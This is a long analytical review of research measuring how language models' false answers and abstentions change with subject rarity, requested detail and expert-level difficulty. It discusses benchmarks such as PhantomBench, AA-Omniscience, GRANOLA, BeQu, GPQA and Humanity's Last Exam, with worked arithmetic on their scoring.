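Real results don't clearly show such a peak. In *Head-to-Tail*, Llama 2's share of wrong answers rose as subjects became rarer, as in the last column, while GPT-4's fell. GPT-4 may already have been past its peak, since it answered only about 40% of the questions on the most popular subjects correctly, but three popularity groups are too few to tell.

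Bang and colleagues tested models with made-up names and found that the models were less likely to accept a name as real for places of middling frequency than for rare or common ones, the opposite of a peak in the middle. This result is only indirect evidence about real subjects, because a model that answers a question about a real subject may be right.

Half-familiar subjects may therefore produce the most false answers, but these results don't establish it. A better test would use the same kind of question for subjects ranging from household names to people with hardly any presence online, and measure wrong answers as a share of all questions. Any peak would probably fall in a different place for each model, because it depends on how quickly the model starts declining to answer as subjects become less familiar.

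### PhantomBench

Questions about very rare subjects are hard to grade because reliable answers are difficult to find. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about concepts that don't exist. Any answer that treats such a concept as real is false, so the test needs no answer key.

They made 62,411 of these concepts from real ones. For technical terms, they replaced some of the words with others, including blends of two words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named things, they joined a common pattern to a more specific phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", an imaginary conference. They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded any name that appeared in them, which removed 28% of the candidates.

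The questions either ask whether the concept exists or assume that it does, for example by asking what it means or when it began. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. The table shows how often five models failed to abstain on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
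| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Models that correctly doubt an invented term when asked directly whether it exists often explain it when the question assumes it is real. Gemma 3 12B, for example, placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. Users are more likely to ask what an unfamiliar term means than whether it exists, so the higher false-answer rates on questions that assume the term is real are probably closer to ordinary use.

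Larger models did not consistently abstain more. In the Qwen 3 family, false answers mostly became less common as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. In Bang and colleagues' tests of invented names, larger models generally did abstain more. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 2% of generated names, while Mistral models accepted more than three quarters. But model families also differ in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

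Specialist training had mixed effects too. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, gave false answers for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral and SaulLM, medical and legal versions of Mistral 7B, did worse than the general model. SaulLM's rate on legal terms was 90%, compared with 64% for Mistral 7B.

An abstention can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their judge model had counted as abstentions and found that 11 made a false claim about something else. One reply doubted the train crash but described a different incident that apparently never happened.

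### Can invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen tested this by also asking eight models about real concepts. Rare concepts had at most 15 matches in the documents, and common ones had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

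The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting that the name was a typo. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the median difference in the mix of types was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

This is reasonable evidence that models that readily decline to discuss invented concepts will also decline to discuss very rare real ones. But the correlation would be high even if models always abstained 20 points more often on invented concepts than on rare ones. Abstention rates on common concepts are mostly low, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they are not independent.

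Abstention rates don't measure errors. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about invented concepts and 40 of 100 about rare ones. All 40 answers about invented concepts are false, but if 25 of the answers about rare concepts are correct, only 15 are false. PhantomBench can therefore show how readily a model answers when it should abstain, but not how many false answers it gives about real concepts.

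The invented concepts are also slightly unrealistic. Two people rated the invented named things as less specific than rare real ones, although they rated invented and real terms as about equally specific. Some of the invented concepts may also exist, since a web search flagged 4.6% of those checked as real, but removing them didn't change the findings.

PhantomBench also covers only an extreme kind of rarity, in which a name appears nowhere in the training text and is familiar only through its parts. A subject with a short Wikipedia article may be familiar enough to make a model answer, and researchers still need real subjects to study this partial familiarity.

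### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience uses questions about real facts to measure how much a model knows and how readily it guesses. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages.

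An automated system using GPT-5 writes the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources. It then removes or revises questions that are too easy, too similar to others, or ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system added that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because the answer depended on one source.

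Each question must have a single short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. We can therefore learn little from the scores about everyday questions, and without an easy tier, we can't use them to measure how reliability falls with depth.

The grading rules affect what counts as a false answer. When a question asks who proposed a thought experiment, a reply of "I don't know" counts as an abstention even if it also names two philosophers as possibilities and one of them is correct. But "1.5" counts as wrong when the answer key gives the software version as "1.5.0". Some answers marked wrong are therefore incomplete rather than invented.

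### Launch results

Jackson and colleagues published results for 36 models in November 2025. Only three had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The table shows four of the models. The wrong-answer shares and the last three net scores were calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
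|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional hallucination rate, yet its net score was below zero because it gave so few correct answers. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a smaller penalty of half a point per wrong answer would reduce the advantage of declining.

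The low scores partly reflect the choice of hard questions. Adding easier ones would have raised every model's net score. The ranking also varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Later models sometimes scored higher while guessing more, because more correct answers can make up for more guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch with a conditional hallucination rate of 88%. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its conditional rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

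### The October 2026 revision

By October 2026, leading models were answering many of the questions correctly. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, then added new ones and corrected others. It also changed the judge model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version, so a lower score doesn't mean a model got worse.

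Removing easy questions can lower the net score without changing the conditional hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. Its net score is 50, and its conditional hallucination rate is 67%. If the company removes 40 questions that the model answered correctly, the net score falls to 17, but the conditional rate stays at 67% because it counts only questions the model didn't answer correctly. The conditional rate should therefore change less between versions, apart from the effects of new questions and a new judge model.

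At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest conditional hallucination rate, 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%. That rate was measured on the old questions, but the revision is very unlikely to explain so large a drop. Google's newer models evidently decline to answer far more often when they lack the answer.

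### What the published scores imply

The net score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer share. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so its wrong-answer share is 68 − 46, or 22%. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 32% of the questions, so its conditional hallucination rate is 22 / 32, or about 69%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the rate is between 65% and 73%.

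The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%, imply an accuracy of about 59%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

On 100 questions of this kind, Fable 5.1 would give about nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

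Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. Wrong answers can make up at most about 4% of its responses, including abstentions. But its net score wasn't in the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%, about 20 points below Fable 5.1's.

Fable 5.1's results may not all come from one model, because Artificial Analysis lists it with a "default fallback", which passes some questions to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions given to the earlier Claude Fable 5 were passed to Opus 4.8.

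The way a test combines its measures can also create odd incentives. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the conditional hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answers one it had previously declined. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers are now out of 31 failures instead of 32, so its conditional rate rises from about 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. On these rounded figures, the extra correct answer slightly lowers the model's overall score. The net score avoids this flaw because every correct answer raises it.

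## What happens when a question asks for finer detail

Questions about rare subjects often also ask for fine details, but researchers can separate the effects of rarity and detail by keeping the subject the same and asking for more exact facts about it. A model may correctly answer that the film director David Lean died in the 1990s but fail to give the exact date, April 16, 1991.

### Precise wording and precise answers

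"On what date did Lean die?" requires an exact answer but doesn't make clear which Lean is meant. "In what decade did David Lean, the director of *Lawrence of Arabia*, die?" identifies the person but requires only a rough answer. The added detail about Lean may help the model retrieve the fact, whereas asking for an exact date gives the model no such help and leaves many more ways to be wrong.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 369,837 questions from 13 existing question sets for features such as negation, ambiguous words and lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. A question counted as safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. The scoring formula also includes text overlap, but with too little weight to overturn the judge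 model's verdict.

Underspecified wording was the feature most strongly linked to more hallucination. It multiplied the odds of a question falling into a riskier category by 2.38. If 20% of well-specified questions were risky, for example, about 37% of otherwise similar underspecified ones would be.

Extra words don't always help, though. Questions with excessive detail had 1.28 times the odds of error of those without it, and questions with complicated clauses had 1.76 times the odds. Constraints probably help when they narrow the answer and hurt when they only make the question harder to follow.

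Questions that require knowledge of a particular field were no riskier on average (odds ratio 1.003). Watson and colleagues describe this effect as mixed and suggest it depends on how familiar the model is with the field. The result doesn't show that specialist questions are as easy as general ones, because many of the questions came with answer options and a yes-or-no label for specialist content doesn't separate school science from the working knowledge of a profession.

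These are correlations from a single model, and the odds ratios don't adjust for which set a question came from. The link with underspecified wording still held when the researchers left out each set in turn, but some of that link may come from grading. A vague question can have several right answers, and a judge model with only one of them in its answer key may mark the others as hallucinations.

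### Grading at several levels of detail

Most tests accept answers at only one level of detail, so "1991" can count as wrong when the key gives a full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose accepting answers at several levels, a method they call GRANOLA. They applied it to 12,452 questions from EntityQuestions. For each question, they looked up short Wikidata descriptions of the entities in the question and its answer, then had PaLM 2-L, a Google model, list correct answers from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

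The lists average 2.9 answers. In a manual check of 124 questions, every generated answer was true. But 9% of cases had a problem with the order of the levels, and 6% had an answer that required no knowledge of the subject, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

GRANOLA accuracy counts a reply as correct if it matches any answer on the list. A second measure, informativeness, gives less credit for vaguer answers. A match with the i-th answer on the list scores

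exp(−λ(i − 1))

where λ sets how quickly the credit shrinks. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a stricter score for dates, which subtracts a point for a wrong answer. A correct answer that narrows the date to a period of w years scores

log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365)

This treats a thousand-year window as no information and an exact day as full information. The table applies both methods to possible replies about Lean's death, with λ set to 0.5 and four levels in the key: day, month, year and decade.

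| Reply | Graded against the exact date | GRANOLA accuracy | GRANOLA informativeness | Ellinger and Groh's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16, 1991 | Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| April 1991 | Wrong | Correct | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1991 | Wrong | Correct | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| The 1990s | Wrong | Correct | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| May 3, 1994 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| I don't know | Abstention | Left out | 0 | 0 |

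The answer "May 3, 1994" has the right decade but gets no credit because the rest of the date is false. Repeating the question can show whether the model gives the right decade consistently. If it also answers "January 12, 1991" and "August 30, 1997", the three answers agree only on the decade.

Yona and colleagues built a method called DRAG on this idea. It samples several replies and has a language model state what they have in common, or abstain if they share nothing meaningful. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, an academic, it gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958.

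### What models know about rare subjects

The GRANOLA questions ask about people, places and organisations, not dates as in the Bils example. With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-L matched the original answer on 49.5% of them, and accepting coarser answers added only 5.6 points. The model nearly always gave an exact answer, even when that answer was wrong. With DRAG, accepting coarser answers added almost 20 points.

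Some of that gain came with a loss of detail. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36% and raised correct but coarse answers from about 5% to 20%. The model abstained on another 7% of questions. Fully detailed correct answers therefore fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also discarded details that the model had right. Yona and colleagues still found a net gain in informativeness.

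Exact and coarse accuracy differed most for rare subjects. When the researchers sorted the questions by Wikipedia page views, PaLM 2-L's exact accuracy with DRAG fell steeply as subjects became less popular, while its accuracy at any level of detail levelled off. They conclude that models store some knowledge about very rare entities, but that this knowledge is less precise.

Some of this apparent knowledge may be guesswork, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model with no information about a person can guess from a Russian-sounding name that they were born in Russia, but it is much less likely to guess the city. If the question asks who wrote a play, "a playwright" is an even easier answer.

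Ellinger and Groh provide evidence that this problem is serious. On GRANOLA questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, they compared four models' replies with generic ones such as "an author". A correct reply beat a wrong one, and if both were correct, the more specific reply won. Against each model, the generic replies won more often than they lost. A curve that levels off for rare subjects could therefore partly reflect how easy it is to say something true. Subtracting the score someone could get from the question's wording alone would give a better estimate of what the model knows.

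### The right year and the wrong day

Dates are a cleaner test of specificity, because every date has the same levels of detail and a person's name rarely reveals the year. Ellinger and Groh asked models for the birth and death dates of famous people, taken from a Wikipedia list of its most important biographies. They graded each model's replies as given, then reduced the more detailed dates to a coarser level and graded them again.

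| Model | Accuracy as given | Accuracy after cutting | Cut to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% | 87% | Century |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | Year |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% | 84% | Year |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | Year |

Ministral had the right year but a wrong month or day on more than a third of the questions. Qwen was 11 points more accurate than Gemma on the replies as given, but the two were about equal when the dates were cut to the year. The effect was smaller for places, where cutting Ministral's answers to the country raised its accuracy from 44% to 64%.

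The grading rules somewhat exaggerate the gain for dates. Wikidata records only a year for some historical figures, and the test marks a more exact date wrong because it can't be checked against the answer key. If the same answer is shortened to the year, it is marked correct, though the full date may also have been right.

Exact dates are harder partly because they contain more information. Picking one year out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and picking the day within that year takes another 8.5. Texts also probably give the year of a famous person's death more often than the day, so a model has had more chances to learn the year.

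A model that can estimate its confidence at each level of detail could choose the most useful answer. The next table shows this using Ellinger and Groh's score and invented probabilities for a model that is fairly confident of the decade but not of the day.

| Level | Score if right | Answering pays above | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% | 10% | −0.80 |
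| Month | 0.73 | 58% | 20% | −0.65 |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | 60% | −0.08 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | 95% | +0.29 |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | +0.17 |

The decade is the best answer here. The year is more likely right than wrong, but giving it loses points on average, because a correct year earns only about half a point and a wrong one loses a whole point.

Ellinger and Groh trained models to make this choice. They sampled 20 replies to each question and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. They then trained the model to answer with that value, or with "I don't know" if there was none. Before training, Gemma's answer for the date of Lean's death was April 20, 1991. After training, it was April 1991, which is correct.

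Training raised Ministral's average score for dates from −0.24 to 0.30 and Gemma's from −0.03 to 0.16. But a very simple rule, never giving more detail than the year, would have raised Gemma's score to 0.30 without training. The researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the test results, so the comparison favours the rule.

Agreement between replies also doesn't guarantee that they are true. All 20 of Gemma's sampled replies gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898, but he was born in 1893. The trained model repeated the error.

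*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) similarly rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms, which made answers to SimpleQA and Natural Questions more factual. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) does this within long answers, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. Across five models, this kept more information at a given level of risk than seven other methods.

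Specificity is harder to measure when answers have no fixed levels. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) scores how fine-grained any text is, and applies the score separately to questions, reference answers and model replies. This could help researchers separate precise wording from precise answers, but the score is still rough. When Ellinger and Groh checked it against people's judgements of which of two answers was finer, the agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding word count raised the agreement to 0.48.

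### From broad classes to narrow ones

A question can also ask for finer detail by moving down a taxonomy, which sorts things into broad classes and then into narrower ones. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) tested whether models could place classes correctly at each level. Accuracy tended to fall from the top level to the bottom in most taxonomies, including those for shopping categories, computing topics, languages and diseases.

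Two taxonomies didn't follow this pattern. Most models suddenly improved at the lowest level of the NCBI classification of living things, and they also improved towards the bottom of OAE, a taxonomy of adverse medical events. In both, the names of narrow classes often resemble those of the classes above them. For example, anyone can see that *Quercus robur* belongs to the genus *Quercus* without knowing that it is an oak. Narrow classes tend to appear less often in text, so the decline in the other taxonomies probably reflects rarity as well as specificity.

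### Early and late facts in a biography

In a long answer, the model sets the amount of detail. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into single-fact statements, and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT wrote about 35 statements per biography, and 58% of them were supported.

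That score counts irrelevant facts as failures. The claim error rate, which was about 35% for ChatGPT, excludes them because nobody checked them.

In biographies written by ChatGPT, the share of supported facts fell from 80% for the people who appeared most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. These figures exclude the 14% of biographies that ChatGPT declined to write. If those were mostly about obscure people, the figures understate how much less often it could give supported facts about them.

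All three systems also made more errors later in the biographies. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons. Biographies tend to start with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Both effects grow as the text goes on, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline comes from finer detail. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask for the same facts in a different order.

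### Asking for everything a model knows

FActScore measures whether the facts in an answer are right, but not how many the model left out. Giordano and Razniewski's test, BeQu, measures both, as precision and recall. It covers 10,000 random Wikipedia subjects. The reference for each is its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, from which a language model extracted 110 facts on average.

To measure precision, a judge model compares each fact that the tested model lists with the ten most relevant passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. To measure recall, the judge decides whether the listed facts imply each reference fact. In a small check, its verdicts matched people's 84% of the time for precision and 75% for recall. The main comparison used 500 of the subjects and, for every model, a sample of 1,000 facts for each measure.

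| Model | Facts listed per subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 89% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 93% | 9% |

Precision can understate accuracy here because the reference texts are incomplete and may omit a true fact. The passages contradicted 7% of the facts GPT-5.4 listed and neither supported nor contradicted another 9%. If the judge model's verdicts are right, between 7% and 16% of the listed facts were false.

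GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of all 20 models but ranked third from last on the score combining precision and recall. It listed only about four facts per subject and got nearly all of them right. In a separate comparison of nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, precision stayed between 75% and 88%. The combined score rose from 0.135 to 0.443, mainly because recall improved, so measuring only precision would have missed most of the progress.

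Recall depends partly on how much of its stored knowledge a model includes in its answers. With more thinking effort, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31%, but its precision fell from 85% to 77%. It left 90 of the 500 subjects blank at low effort and 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little.

GPT-5.4 also returned nothing when asked to describe 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 blanks in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training caused this difference.

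The models didn't reliably decline to answer when they should have. For 100 subjects that don't exist, such as a Dresden underground railway, GPT-5.4 made up 213 facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made up 617 about 91.

### Asking for more facts

BeQu's standard prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for less popular ones. Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers to test the effect of asking for more. The models ran with thinking turned off in these tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the main comparison.

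| Facts requested (popular / less popular) | GPT-5.4: listed | Precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2: listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 / 1 | 11 | 78% | 21% | 11 | 69% | 20% |
| 25–50 / 3–5 | 19 | 73% | 25% | 28 | 55% | 26% |
| 33–66 / 3–7 | 24 | 72% | 28% | 38 | 55% | 28% |
| 50–100 / 5–10 | 24 | 71% | 26% | 36 | 54% | 27% |
| 100–200 / 10–20 | 26 | 72% | 27% | 56 | 49% | 27% |

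Both models followed the requested numbers only loosely. Between the first and third rows, DeepSeek added about 27 facts per subject, and its precision fell by 14 points. This implies that about half of the added facts were supported, compared with 69% of the facts in its shortest lists. For GPT-5.4, about two thirds of the added facts were supported, compared with 78% in its shortest lists. These are rough estimates, because the precision figures weight every subject equally, regardless of how many facts the model listed.

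The drop suggests that models tend to list high-confidence facts first. Asking for a longer list is therefore somewhat like asking a series of deeper questions about the same subject, except that the model still selects which facts to give.

Asking for even more facts had little benefit. Between the third and last rows, DeepSeek listed about 18 more facts per subject, but its recall didn't rise. The extra facts were wrong, repeated earlier ones or were outside what the reference covered. Llama 4 Scout never listed more than about eight facts per subject, and its recall stayed between 5% and 7%.

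### How a model's choice of facts can hide the decline

Giordano and Razniewski also compared 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements.

| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4: precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 20 to 49 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Fewer than 20 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

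DeepSeek's precision fell by 12 points from the most popular group to the least, while GPT-5.4's did not clearly fall. DeepSeek was therefore less successful than GPT-5.4 at leaving out facts it was likely to get wrong.

A model can be equally precise about two subjects even if it knows less about one of them. Suppose there are 50 facts worth knowing about each of two people, one famous and one obscure. A model lists 40 facts about the famous person and gets 32 right, then lists 10 about the obscure person and gets 8 right. Its precision is 80% for both.

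If someone instead asks about all 50 facts, one at a time, the model gives the same answers as before and has to guess at the facts it left out. It gets 3 of the remaining 10 right for the famous person and 6 of the remaining 40 for the obscure one. Its accuracy is then 70% (35 out of 50) for the famous person and 28% (14 out of 50) for the obscure one. The decline already existed when the model chose which facts to include, but it shows up in the accuracy only when the user chooses them.

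This may help explain why ChatGPT's precision fell sharply for rare people in 2023 while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. ChatGPT had to write a biography, whereas BeQu's prompt allows short or empty lists. The models also differ greatly, and BeQu leaves out the most obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, GPT-5's long answers were clearly less accurate for obscure subjects, so newer models can't always avoid the decline by choosing what to write.

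Recall shows the difference in the invented example, at 64% for the famous person and 16% for the obscure one. But it overstates the gap in knowledge, because the model could have answered questions about some of the facts it left out. A cautious model can have low recall for the same reason, as Claude Opus 4.6 did at low effort.

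## What specialist questions written by experts show

Some questions are deep because only people with specialist training can write them or check the answers. Page views and databases are little help with these, so researchers pay or persuade experts to write them. The two best-known tests produced this way are GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist almost entirely of hard questions. A score on either measures a model's accuracy on hard questions but doesn't show how that accuracy changes between easier questions and harder ones.

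### GPQA

In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". They hired people who had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for one, to write questions with four answer options. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Three experts in other fields also tried it, with full web access. Writers earned bonuses when the experts in the field got their questions right and those from other fields got them wrong.

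The experts answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The outsiders answered 34% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA Diamond consists of the hardest 198 questions, mostly ones that both experts answered correctly and at least two of the three outsiders got wrong.

Rein and colleagues used people to select the GPQA questions and did not discard those that language models could answer. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA's main set when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index because leading models were scoring close to the maximum.

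This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from better factual knowledge. Many GPQA questions ask for the product of a series of chemical reactions or the result of a calculation, so a model needs both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. In Li's comparison of models of the same size, GPQA scores rose steadily across release dates while recall of isolated facts hardly changed, which suggests that better reasoning explains much of the improvement.

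### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because older tests had become too easy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. The new exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

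Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* by testing them on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contributors submitted each question with its answer. Every model had to fail a question that required a written answer, but one model could succeed on a multiple-choice question, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then suggested revisions, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set.

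One well-known question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A specialist in bird anatomy may know the answer, but no one could work it out by reasoning alone. About two fifths of the exam is mathematics, though, where a model can fail despite knowing every relevant definition. Scale AI says the exam tests both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, so the overall score can't show how reliable a model is on deep facts.

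A model's separate scores in, say, chemistry and the humanities are also weak evidence of different strengths. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to the text-only multiple-choice questions. They found that models good at one subject tended to be good at the others, and that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers.

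### What the filter does to later scores

The models used to select the questions were bound to score badly. At launch, GPT-4o got less than 4% and o1 less than 10%. They scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

This variation also means that some of the later improvement isn't real. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. About a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), all five will fail and the question will enter the exam. When the same models try it again, each will be right 20% of the time, even though none has learned anything. The effect is probably small for very hard questions, but it matters when scores start near zero.

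The filter has a bigger effect on comparisons with other tests. Suppose an old model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 equally deep questions. A newer model correctly answers 590 of those 600 and 210 of the other 400, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If researchers keep only the 400 questions that the old model failed, the newer model's accuracy drops 27 points to 53%, even though those questions are no more obscure or detailed than the full set.

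Questions with a wrong reference answer are also more likely to pass the filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the model missed and, if the model never matches a wrong reference answer, all 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the set to 21%, so even a perfect model could score at most 79%. Expert review should remove some of them, but *HLE-Verified* (2026) found many wrong or unverifiable answers among the exam's problematic questions.

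Contributors also had a reason to look for weaknesses in the models rather than for important facts. If a model answered a question correctly, the contributor could make the question deeper by choosing a more obscure subject, but could also add a reasoning step or make the wording more confusing, neither of which adds depth.

### Knowledge and reasoning in HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of the exam with 1,000 questions, makes it easier to see how much of the exam's difficulty is factual. Its creators refined the questions with research communities, then divided them into 500 that mainly test knowledge and 500 that mainly test reasoning. When Artificial Analysis tests models, they answer without search or other tools. They give an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, and a judge model compares the answer with the key.

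Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for both halves in October. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Knowledge | Gap | Share of failures on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% | 20 points | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% | 28 points | 69% |

About two thirds of each model's failures were on knowledge questions. If Opus 5.5 had done as well on knowledge as on reasoning, it would have scored 78% overall instead of 68%, regaining 10 of the 32 points it lost. GPT-6 Astra would have regained 14 of the 36 points it lost. The 95% margin of error on each model's gap between knowledge and reasoning scores is about six points, so chance can't explain either one.

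The two models did equally well on reasoning, so the difference in their overall scores comes entirely from knowledge, though this may not be true of other models. Claude Fable 5.1 came third on HLE-Diamond, with 60%, although it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, where a language model writes the specialist questions.

Nobody matched the two halves for difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that specialist facts are inherently harder than specialist reasoning. But contributors tested the original questions of both kinds on models from 2024, which failed nearly all of them, so it's plausible that models have since improved faster at reasoning than at recalling obscure facts. This fits Li's results, though Li compared models of the same size, and the leading models of 2026 may be much larger than those of 2024.

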